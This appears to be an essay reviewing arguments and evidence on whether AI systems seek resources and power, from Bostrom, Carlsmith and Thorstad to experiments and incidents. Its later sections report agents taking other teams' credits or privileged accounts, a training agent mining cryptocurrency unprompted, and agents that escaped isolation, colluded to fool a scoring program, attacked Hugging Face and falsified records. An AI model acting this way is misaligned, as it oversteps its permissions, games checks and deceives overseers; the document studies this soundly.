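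They also acknowledge that no real system can literally maximise expected utility, so the model may have little bearing on which strategies a realistic agent could find. They are confident only that a sufficiently powerful system of roughly this kind would strip a region "if it could figure out how to do so". An actual system may be unable to find such a plan.

### Random desires and robust plans

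Gallow approaches the second premise without a model of resources. He asks what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random, and finds that instrumental rationality produces three biases, which don't include one towards acquiring resources. The agent is biased towards choices that leave less up to chance and towards preserving its present desires. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, reports the third bias as one towards keeping options open.

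A truck gives a driver more options, so the last bias favours taking it. But if she has to gamble to get it, the bias against chance favours not taking the gamble. A reader described a decision with a similar conflict, and Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He added that anyone who wants to dispute his results should question how he spreads probability over desires, since the rest is standard expected utility theory. His findings depend on the choice of goal distribution, as POWER does.

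Sharadin's objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* concerns a vaguer part of the premise, the idea of promoting a goal. Arguments such as Bostrom's need an account of what this means. Sharadin considers accounts on which it means making it more likely that the goal is achieved, and others based on "fit", and argues that neither kind supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

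One difficulty for the probabilistic account is that "more likely" requires a comparison. A truck raises a driver's chance of reaching a far place from 0 to 1 compared with being on foot, but it may add nothing compared with spending the same money on a taxi. Marginal power gain makes the premise precise by fixing the comparison, but an agent deciding what to do also has to consider alternatives such as the taxi.

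Levinstein and Rushing accept a form of instrumental convergence, in which capable agents tend to want robust plans, but deny that agents converge on a list of useful objects. They distinguish control over resources that matter to humanity from "goal robust power", which means being positioned to achieve a particular goal even if circumstances change. If two people take a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down, that person has more goal robust power. What makes a plan robust depends on the goal and the agent. Money does little for someone who wants to be a Catholic monk, and Levinstein and Rushing point out that a car is much more useful for getting to work on time if its owner can drive.

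On this view, the gain from a backup depends on how likely the original plan is to fail. A completely reliable taxi raises the chance of catching the flight from 0.9 to 1 if the bus breaks down one time in ten, but only from 0.99 to 1 if the bus breaks down one time in a hundred. A capable agent with good plans may therefore gain less from extra resources than a less capable one.

Many different plans can be robust, so it is hard to predict which resources an agent will want. Someone who wants 100,000 followers on Twitter could become famous, get rich and pay people to follow, learn to write scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to follow. Levinstein and Rushing imagine an AI system that wants to calculate digits of π. It might leave chip factories under others' control and help maintain an economy that keeps making better chips. Or it might seed the galaxy with hardy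 microorganisms that do the calculation. The second plan is poor evidence that the system would limit the resources it takes, since organisms spread across a galaxy would also use a great deal of matter.

Levinstein and Rushing conclude that we should be agnostic about whether an AI system would seek control over the resources people need. They personally estimate a 25% probability that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. Robustness thus weakens the inference that an AI will want a particular resource because that resource helps with many goals, but their estimate still implies a substantial risk.

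### Costs, risks and alternatives

A resource can help with nearly any goal and still not be worth getting. In Levinstein and Rushing's example, the US presidency gives its holder control over an enormous range of things, but it would get in the way of someone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid the media.

Carlsmith offers a fuller account of such trade-offs in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He writes that he left instrumental convergence too amorphous in some of his earlier work. An AI system's having some incentive to seek power doesn't make it rational to do so overall. He therefore compares the best option that involves "going rogue", or seeking power in unintended and problematic ways, with the best option that doesn't. Besides the chance of success, the comparison depends on four things:

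- Satisfaction is how good the best non-rogue option is for the agent.
- Ambition is how much the agent values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there.
- Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

In a simplified version, let p be the chance of success, V the value of succeeding, L the value of failing, I the inhibition and S the satisfaction. If the agent dislikes the necessary acts equally whether or not they work, it goes rogue when

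p · V + (1 − p) · L − I > S

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million and would then have to live abroad under a false identity. Suppose her present life is worth 0.6 to her, the money in hiding is worth 0.8, getting caught is worth 0, and her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts 0.1. The attempt is worth 0.3, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above about 88%. If her dislike of stealing subtracted 0.2 instead, she wouldn't do it even if success were certain.

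Operability affects the value of succeeding, because the agent may have to use its gains under bad conditions. A fugitive can do less with $10 million than someone who can open a bank account. Carlsmith also requires that the agent have time to get the power and use it. An AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might in principle be able to use more computing power, but not have time to get it by hacking.

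Tarsney suggests that the most interesting calculation would be how many agents take such a risk when they have only a limited chance of success and lose a lot if they fail. He leaves this to future research, but the library example gives a small version of it. An agent can either accept equal chances for the three towns or try to take over the council's decision, which succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the library goes to the town it likes least. If its favourite town is worth 1, its least favourite 0 and the other m, accepting equal chances is worth (1 + m)/3 and the attempt is worth p. If utilities are independent and uniform, m is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the share of agents that make the attempt is 3p − 1 when p is between 1/3 and 2/3.

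| Chance of success | Equal chances otherwise | Equal chances otherwise, inhibition of 0.1 | Favourite town already has a 60% chance, the others 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% try | None try | None try |
| 50% | 50% try | 20% try | None try |
| 60% | 80% try | 50% try | None try |
| 70% | All try | 80% try | 50% try |
| 80% | All try | All try | All try |

All these agents would take control if doing so had no downside. Whether they try depends on their chances of success, their scruples and what they can expect if they don't. Carlsmith calls attempts to change an agent's circumstances "option control" and attempts to change what it wants "motivation control". Societies use both against crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI safety have concentrated too much on extreme cases of each, such as an AI system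 that people could trust with any amount of power.

The bottom row of the table is close to the case the classic arguments assume. Much of that literature is about a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. As Carlsmith explains, such a system has no reason to worry about failure and can probably find a route that avoids any actions it is inhibited about taking. The third premise then requires only that the system value having taken over at least somewhat more than its best alternative.

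Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible", but not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would have this kind of advantage if AI capabilities increase very quickly. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new one. He is less hopeful about avoiding a broader danger, in which people remain in control only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because active efforts to restrict them succeed.

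His framework was designed for rogue behaviour, but agents often acquire resources without going rogue. An AI agent that rents a server with its company's approval has little reason to hold back and would lose little if it failed. Ordinary purchases like this one satisfy the third premise most easily, and they are also the least alarming.

### From useful to pursued

Even if a resource is worth getting, an agent will pursue it only if it meets certain conditions, which Carlsmith lists. The system must be able to search over plans and choose between them, its behaviour must follow from that planning, and it must stick to a plan long enough to finish it. It must also consider the option of seeking power, since it could fail to think of a plan that it would have liked. And it must care at least a little about outcomes in the world. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these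 conditions, and that companies have strong reasons to build systems that meet all or nearly all of them, because they want AI systems that can design experiments or run a business.

Thorstad objects to inferring what agents will pursue from what would be useful to them. He divides Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence into two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that attaining certain things would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom presents the second claim as following from the first, but agents have several goals and don't always pursue one at the expense of the others. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people,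 fairness and the rule of law.

One can reply that this only redescribes the third premise, since scruples are a drawback like any other. That is correct for an agent whose utility function includes everything it cares about, and an expected utility maximiser would pursue whatever remained worthwhile. But the reply also means that Goal Realization is not enough to predict what the agent will do, because we need to know all its goals and not just that money helps with most of them.

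In his 2024 paper, Thorstad argues that the best-known theorems leave this out. He finds it unsurprising that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent strips resources from a region it is indifferent to. He notes that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. When the agent does care about a region, what it does there depends on how much it cares. In the Bit Universe, the designers presumably set the weights. If they gave a high weight to the region where people live, the agent would move resources into it.

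Benson-Tilsen and Soares anticipate part of this. An agent that gives our region a high weight would still rearrange it to suit its own preferences, and they think human preferences are too complicated for the agent's to match. Thorstad answers that this claim may be important but their theorems don't support it. He seems right about the theorems, which would hold even if the agent's preferences were identical to ours.

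Thorstad also suggests ways to stop an agent from making terrible trade-offs. One is to have it estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². If an act is worth 10 and γ is 0.5, its weighted value is 5, or 2.5 with γ², so the agent prefers a safe act worth 6. But if the dangerous act is worth 1,000, the agent still chooses it, because its weighted value is at least 250. Thorstad also proposes ignoring every act for which γ falls below some threshold, which avoids this problem. The agent would still need good estimates of γ, though, and if it compares millions of plans, it is likely to find some for which its estimate is much too high.

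The 2024 paper also objects that the theorems treat AI systems as "wise fools", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Language models can already reproduce many human moral judgements. For his 2026 paper, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and gave moral reasons.

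This is good evidence that the model understood the request better than a literal-minded optimiser would. It is weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do during a long task, because a model can understand a moral reason without acting on it. A system that hid its goals would also have given the reassuring answer, and Thorstad himself lists such deception among the reasons misaligned goals are hard to detect.

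The usual examples of AI systems with the wrong goals don't settle the matter either. In one that Thorstad discusses, a simple agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys where there were plenty of them and ignored the chests. He argues that systems trained on a much wider range of situations are less likely to make such mistakes, and that no known case involves an error nearly as large as the argument needs. The first point is reasonable for mistakes that come from narrow training, but it applies less clearly to situations that training could hardly include, such as a real opportunity to take control of a large part of the economy.

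Thorstad and Tarsney also differ over how much a defender of the argument has to prove. Thorstad wants a positive reason to expect that AI systems will have dangerously deficient values. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about, though he finds it unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard. An argument from ignorance about goals can justify caution before anyone knows how a system behaves, but it is a poor way to predict the behaviour of a system that people have trained and tested extensively.

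### When more stops helping

The final premise, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, holds that a wide range of agents would pursue certain things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that he very much hopes to be paid every month, but that few people rob banks to get more money and very few seek to control the world. He thinks this is partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing, not only because we expect to fail.

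Thorstad thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't close this gap. They use "power" to mean a good position for achieving goals, and an agent might seek that position to save the whales. An agent that wants to keep its options open also needn't want to overpower people. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that overpowering people might reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

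How much an agent wants depends largely on how quickly its marginal gains fall. Suppose each unit of a resource can make one paperclip. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible gains the same amount from every unit. An agent that wants exactly 32 has a satiable goal, one it can fully achieve with limited resources. If it is certain of its count, it gains nothing from the thirty-third unit. An agent whose utility is R/(R + 1) when it has R units falls between the two. Its utility always rises with R but never reaches 1.

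| Units already held | Gain from one more: as many paperclips as possible | Gain from one more: utility R/(R + 1) | Gain from one more: exactly 32 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| 999 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0 |

These differences matter to a dispute about whether AI systems would leave Earth alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Frank Tipler's view that the universe has so many resources that powerful agents would have no need of ours. They reply that this argument works only if stripping Earth uses more resources than it yields, and every square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

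Which side is right depends on the agent's goal. Suppose Earth offers one unit of resources and the agent already has 999 from elsewhere. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible gains as much from Earth as it did from its first unit, so Tipler's point doesn't protect people from it. If the agent's utility is instead R/(R + 1), where R is its resources, taking Earth adds only about 0.000001 to its utility. This agent does better to leave Earth alone if sparing people adds even 0.01 to its utility, or if attacking them carries a tiny risk.

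Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment severe enough for the argument, one for each side of this comparison. Under "catastrophic underweighting", the agent treats some ways of disempowering people as far less bad than they are. Under "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Even an agent with fairly good values could be dangerous if its gains never diminished, and one that was nearly indifferent to people might do no harm if it had little left to gain.

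Satiable goals offer less protection when the agent is uncertain. Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips keeps using resources to check its count. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance of having miscounted, and each check halves the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.05 to its expected utility, and the tenth adds less than 0.0001. If acquiring the equipment for each check carries a 0.1% risk of losing everything, the agent stops after about six checks. If there is no risk and the equipment has no other use, it never stops. A goal that needs few resources therefore limits acquisition only when acquiring more has some downside, and an agent with an overwhelming advantage might not face one.

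One proposal, based on Herbert Simon's 1956 idea of "satisficing", is to build an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, because building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal without limit would also count as good enough. A satisficer might never choose that plan, but its goal doesn't rule it out.

Deadlines limit acquisition too. If a task ends in an hour, a mine that takes a year to open won't help complete it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AI systems that care about the unlimited future, although some tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, require a fairly long view. He warns that a longer horizon could arise by accident. For example, a system trained to be harmless might come to want to minimise harm in the distant future.

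An agent with an insatiable goal also stops gaining when it can no longer use what it acquires. A paperclip factory that can process 100 tonnes of steel a year gets nothing from another 100 tonnes that year, unless it can store the steel, sell it or build a second factory. Each of these takes labour, energy, buyers or land, any of which may run short. Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition avoids this limit by assuming mature technology. Without that assumption, the last premise holds only if the first holds for every additional unit, including the very large quantities that would endanger people.

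No single agent has to want that much, however. Carlsmith distinguishes takeovers by one AI system from cases in which many systems seek power without coordinating. If a million AI agents each gained from a little more electricity and took it, people could face a shortage even though each agent would soon have enough.

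## What AI systems have done with resources

A shortage caused by a million AI agents is still hypothetical, but AI systems have already acquired resources, used them and kept them from others. Such a case is evidence for the instrumental convergence argument only if we know what resource the system acquired, whether the system could use it, and whether the system sought it for that use. The motive is usually the hardest to establish. A language model might take another team's computing credits because they help with its task, because people do this in the text it learned from, or because it misread its instructions.

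### Boxes and ramps

In 2019, OpenAI researchers published an experiment with simulated agents that played hide-and-seek. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Hiders earned reward while no seeker could see them, and seekers earned it when they could see a hider. Neither team earned reward for touching the movable boxes and ramps in the play area.

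At first the agents only ran and chased each other. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together and lock them in place as a shelter. After about another 75 million games, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

A ramp is no use to a hider inside a shelter, but the hiders gained by keeping ramps from the seekers. They began to do this only after the seekers could use ramps, which suggests that they were responding to what a ramp could do, rather than collecting objects out of habit.

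But trial and error is enough to explain the behaviour. Over tens of millions of games, hiders that happened to lock up a ramp lost less often, and training reinforced whatever they had done. The agents need not have planned anything or understood what ramps are for. The experiment therefore can't test the prediction that more capable systems would seek out resources that had never earned them a reward.

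### Changing whether a shortcut helps

To separate instrumental acquisition from habit or imitation, an experiment has to change whether a resource is useful while keeping everything else the same. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, do this with language-model agents that carry out office and computing tasks by typing commands. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In three of them, the shortcut involves a resource:

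| Task | Official procedure | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short | Adjust the service and request a budget extension | Take credits from another team without approval |
| Start a training job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request more quota or priority | Submit the job under a different account with higher privileges |
| Get a report on a ledger of tokens through an audit | Correct the ledger and run the official check | Make a transfer into a restricted reserve |

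In the other four tasks, the shortcut is to tamper with maintenance, cost or shutdown controls, or to leave hidden notes for later sessions.

The resources the agents took were useful for their tasks. Credits kept the service running, and a more privileged account got the job started. But the agents used them immediately, so these tasks measure willingness to take a shortcut and provide little evidence about whether agents stockpile resources for later.

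The researchers ran every task in eight versions. Four of them matter most here:

| Version | Is the shortcut allowed? | Does the official procedure work? | Does the shortcut help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes |
| F | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G | Yes | Yes | No |
| H | No | No | Yes |

The remaining versions tell the agent that someone is watching, make the rules vague, or raise the stakes.

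F and G differ only in that the shortcut helps in F, much as the two neighbours differ only in whether they can drive the truck. An agent that takes the shortcut mainly in F is responding to its usefulness, while one that takes it equally often in both versions is probably acting from habit or imitation.

The shortcut's marginal gain is also much larger in H than in A, although the same rule forbids it in both. In A, the agent can complete the task through the official procedure, so the shortcut saves some time or effort at most. In H, the official procedure fails, and the agent can complete the task only by breaking the rule.

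Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models three times on every combination of task and version, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per version. A program checked the final state of the files and services and found that the agent had taken the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Blocking the official procedure had the clearest effect of all the changes, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points compared with version A. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

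The rate was 15.7 points higher in H than in A, which means 33 more cases. Since there were only 86 cases altogether, the rate in H must have been between 16% and 28%. Agents took the shortcut much more often in H, where they had no other way to succeed, but in at least 72% of those runs they did not use the shortcut to complete the task.

This is some of the best evidence that language-model agents respond to the marginal gain from breaking a rule. It isn't conclusive, because an agent whose official tools keep failing may try whatever else it finds, without reasoning about what would help. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their label for these actions doesn't imply a particular cause.

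Comparing F and G avoids that problem, since the official procedure works in both. However, the shortcut is also allowed in both, so the comparison can't show whether an agent would break a rule because doing so was useful. Also, with 210 runs per version and rates near 5%, a difference of less than about 4 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The 86 cases were also spread unevenly. Two Gemini models account for 66.3% of them. Cases occurred in about 17% of those two models' runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks account for 84.9% of the cases. All ten models faced the same incentives, so incentives alone cannot explain why two of them behaved so differently. How the developers trained those two models, or how the models handled the software, must also matter.

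The researchers kept the tasks short and the stakes low so that models would be less likely to recognise a test or play a role. They had reason to worry about this, because in earlier experiments where models appeared to resist shutdown, follow-up work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. But short, low-stakes tasks are a limited guide to how more capable systems would behave. A stronger agent might find an honest route that these agents missed, or notice a shortcut worth far more than a few credits.

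### Taking more than the task requires

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models acquire resources that their tasks don't call for. Seven models acted as administrators of a Linux computer and worked through ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 steps per task. Another model then read their commands and stated reasons, and flagged resource acquisition, such as hoarding computing time or collecting unneeded data, in 0.87% of 2,800 tasks.

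People then reviewed the 51 cases that the judge had flagged as power-seeking of any kind, and confirmed 40. After this correction, the estimated rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers explicitly told a model to acquire more privileges, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can detect blatant cases, but it may have missed subtler ones. The correction assumes that the judge missed nothing in the 2,749 tasks it did not flag, although people checked only a sample of them. If 1% of those tasks did involve power-seeking, there would be about 27 cases beyond the 40 confirmed.

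The experiment varied whether agents were warned that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests, and whether they were told that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Neither message changes how much an extra resource would help with the task. The judge flagged 1% of tasks when agents received only the termination threat and about 2% in each of the other conditions.

Even a much higher rate would not have been clear evidence of instrumental reasoning, because Azarm and colleagues count as power-seeking only what goes beyond the needs of the assigned task. This measure gives a high score to an agent that hoards out of habit and zero to one that carefully acquires exactly what its task requires. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score came from confusion, when it saw the names of upcoming tasks, guessed what they involved, and started on them without being asked.

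One result suggests that agents may seek more access when they are struggling. The judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7% of the tasks that took an agent 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. But a longer run also contains more commands that a judge could flag, and for several models the researchers found no significant link between the number of steps and power-seeking.

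The agents also had little time to benefit from anything they acquired. Even an agent that sought resources whenever they would help it later would likely show a low rate over ten short tasks. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing agents over days or weeks, when control over a system could build up and become useful.

### Training and instrumental behaviour

Reinforcement learning rewards success, so it might teach a model to pursue whatever helps it succeed. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this on 16 versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. Each version answered the same 76 written prompts. A second model judged whether the answers expressed instrumental behaviour, including evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception.

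| Stage of training | Share of answers judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people or models prefer | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first but ended below its starting point. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% before reinforcement learning to 22.4% at the end. The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the peak, because when Alparslan and colleagues had another model judge the same answers, the two judges agreed on 88% of answers from the final version but only 55% of those from step 200.

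None of the six types of behaviour in the test is resource acquisition as such. The model also only wrote answers, so the study cannot show what it would do with real tools. The results are evidence against the claim that rewarding success always makes a model more instrumental. However, this stage of training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and a copy of itself or a larger budget would presumably not have increased the model's reward. Training in which extra resources do improve the results might have a different effect.

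### When food is plentiful

*TerraLingua* (2026) varies how scarce a resource is, whereas *SysAdmin* varied threats and oversight, and Alparslan and colleagues compared stages of training. Its language-model agents live in a simulated world where they need food, can share energy and can reproduce. The agents were more aggressive and territorial when food was plentiful than in the other conditions.

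If the agents defended territory only to secure food, they should defend it less when food is plentiful. The result therefore looks more like imitation of conflict in human writing than a response to marginal gain. Another possible explanation is that plentiful food lets more agents survive and reproduce, giving each agent more rivals for space.

In another condition, the agents concentrated on creative work. They made about four artefacts each on average, neglected to look for food, and their population collapsed early. They failed to pursue food even though it was within reach and would have helped them do anything else they wanted, including make more artefacts. The models that Lyu and colleagues tested made a similar but milder mistake when they asked for feedback, since information would usually have helped more. Both results are evidence against assuming that agents pursue whatever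 would help them, but a more capable agent might make fewer such mistakes.

### Getting money and computing power

An agent that wanted resources would still have to be able to get them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute includes results from tests of what a model would need to do to copy itself across the internet, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

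Models were best at obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble copying themselves onto the computers and keeping their access. These steps are complements for an agent trying to replicate, because a rented server does not help it replicate if it cannot run a copy of itself there.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting money and a 90% chance of getting computing power, but only a 30% chance of succeeding at each of the two later steps. If the steps are independent, it completes all four about 7% of the time. Making the first two steps certain to succeed would raise that to only 9%, while doubling its chances at each of the later two would raise it to 29%.

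AISI warns that the tests simplify real tasks and that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An identity check in a test is also easier to pass than one run by a bank, which may later ask for more documents. The scores end in summer 2025, so later models may be able to do more.

The tests also don't measure motive, because the evaluators gave the models their goals. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to do so spontaneously. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts.

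### Cryptocurrency mining during training

In at least one case, an agent diverted computing power that nobody had asked it to use. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the incident, which involved ROME, a language-model agent for software work. A security system at Alibaba Cloud raised alarms about traffic from the servers used to train the agent. The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. They then noticed that the alarms coincided with periods when the agent was running code, and they found in its logs that it had started the actions itself.

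The agent used some of the training processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by performing calculations. It did this without being prompted to, and its tasks did not require it. Mining also took computing power away from the agent's own training.

The agent could clearly use the processors, since it ran mining software on them, but it is much less clear that it could use the coins. To gain anything from them, it would have had to keep control of them and buy something that helped with a goal, and its tasks gave it no evident use for money. Without such a use, the marginal gain from mining was zero, or negative if mining slowed the assigned work.

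*Let It Flow* calls the incidents "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. That description fits if the agent was mining to achieve something else, but its tasks included no obvious goal that mining would serve. Mining would presumably have earned no extra reward, so training is unlikely to have taught it directly. The agent may have copied the behavior from code or reports in its training data, since intruders often install mining software on servers they have broken into. It might also have been trying actions more or less at random.

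These explanations could be tested by training similar agents in a sealed environment, some with a shop where coins buy something useful for the task and some without. If the agents mined equally often in both groups, usefulness would not be the cause. The incident shows that an agent in training can divert valuable hardware without anyone asking it to, and that its developers may at first mistake this for an outside attack. It doesn't show whether a more capable agent would divert hardware more often. Such an agent might stay closer to its task, or it might find a use for the money.

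### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, provides much better evidence about motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. METR evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and its investigators worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

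OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data from the software it was attacking. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Many of them began working on ways to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 later took part in the attack.

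Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the required data without completing the tasks. They held back because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of their attempts to get round this check. The attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

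The agents therefore sought information in order to get a passing score, which makes this the most clearly instrumental of the cases here. Their written reasoning shows that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

But METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never included the check that worried the agents, so they could have passed with the data they already had. The agents expected a large marginal gain from the information, but the true gain was zero. How far an agent will go to get a resource depends on the gain it expects, so calculating the true gain is not enough to predict its behavior.

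The agents also used each other as resources. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and groups reached milestones that no member could have reached alone. Some agents joined experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. They may have treated a general method of cheating as a shared goal, or been imitating how people work in teams.

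METR's account has several limits. Its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and some of the relevant messages were missing. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published version. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. An agent's written reasoning may also omit some of the causes of its behaviour.

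The number of participants is also a poor measure of how common such behaviour would be. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the message board, so nobody knows how many would have refused to join. The great majority of those active on it by the afternoon of 11 July were taking part.

The attack also does not show whether these agents would gather resources without limit. Their goal was to pass a test, and METR's explanation of the attack depends on that narrow goal. A more capable agent might have discovered that the check did not exist and so had no reason to attack anyone, but it might also have been better at getting past a real check.
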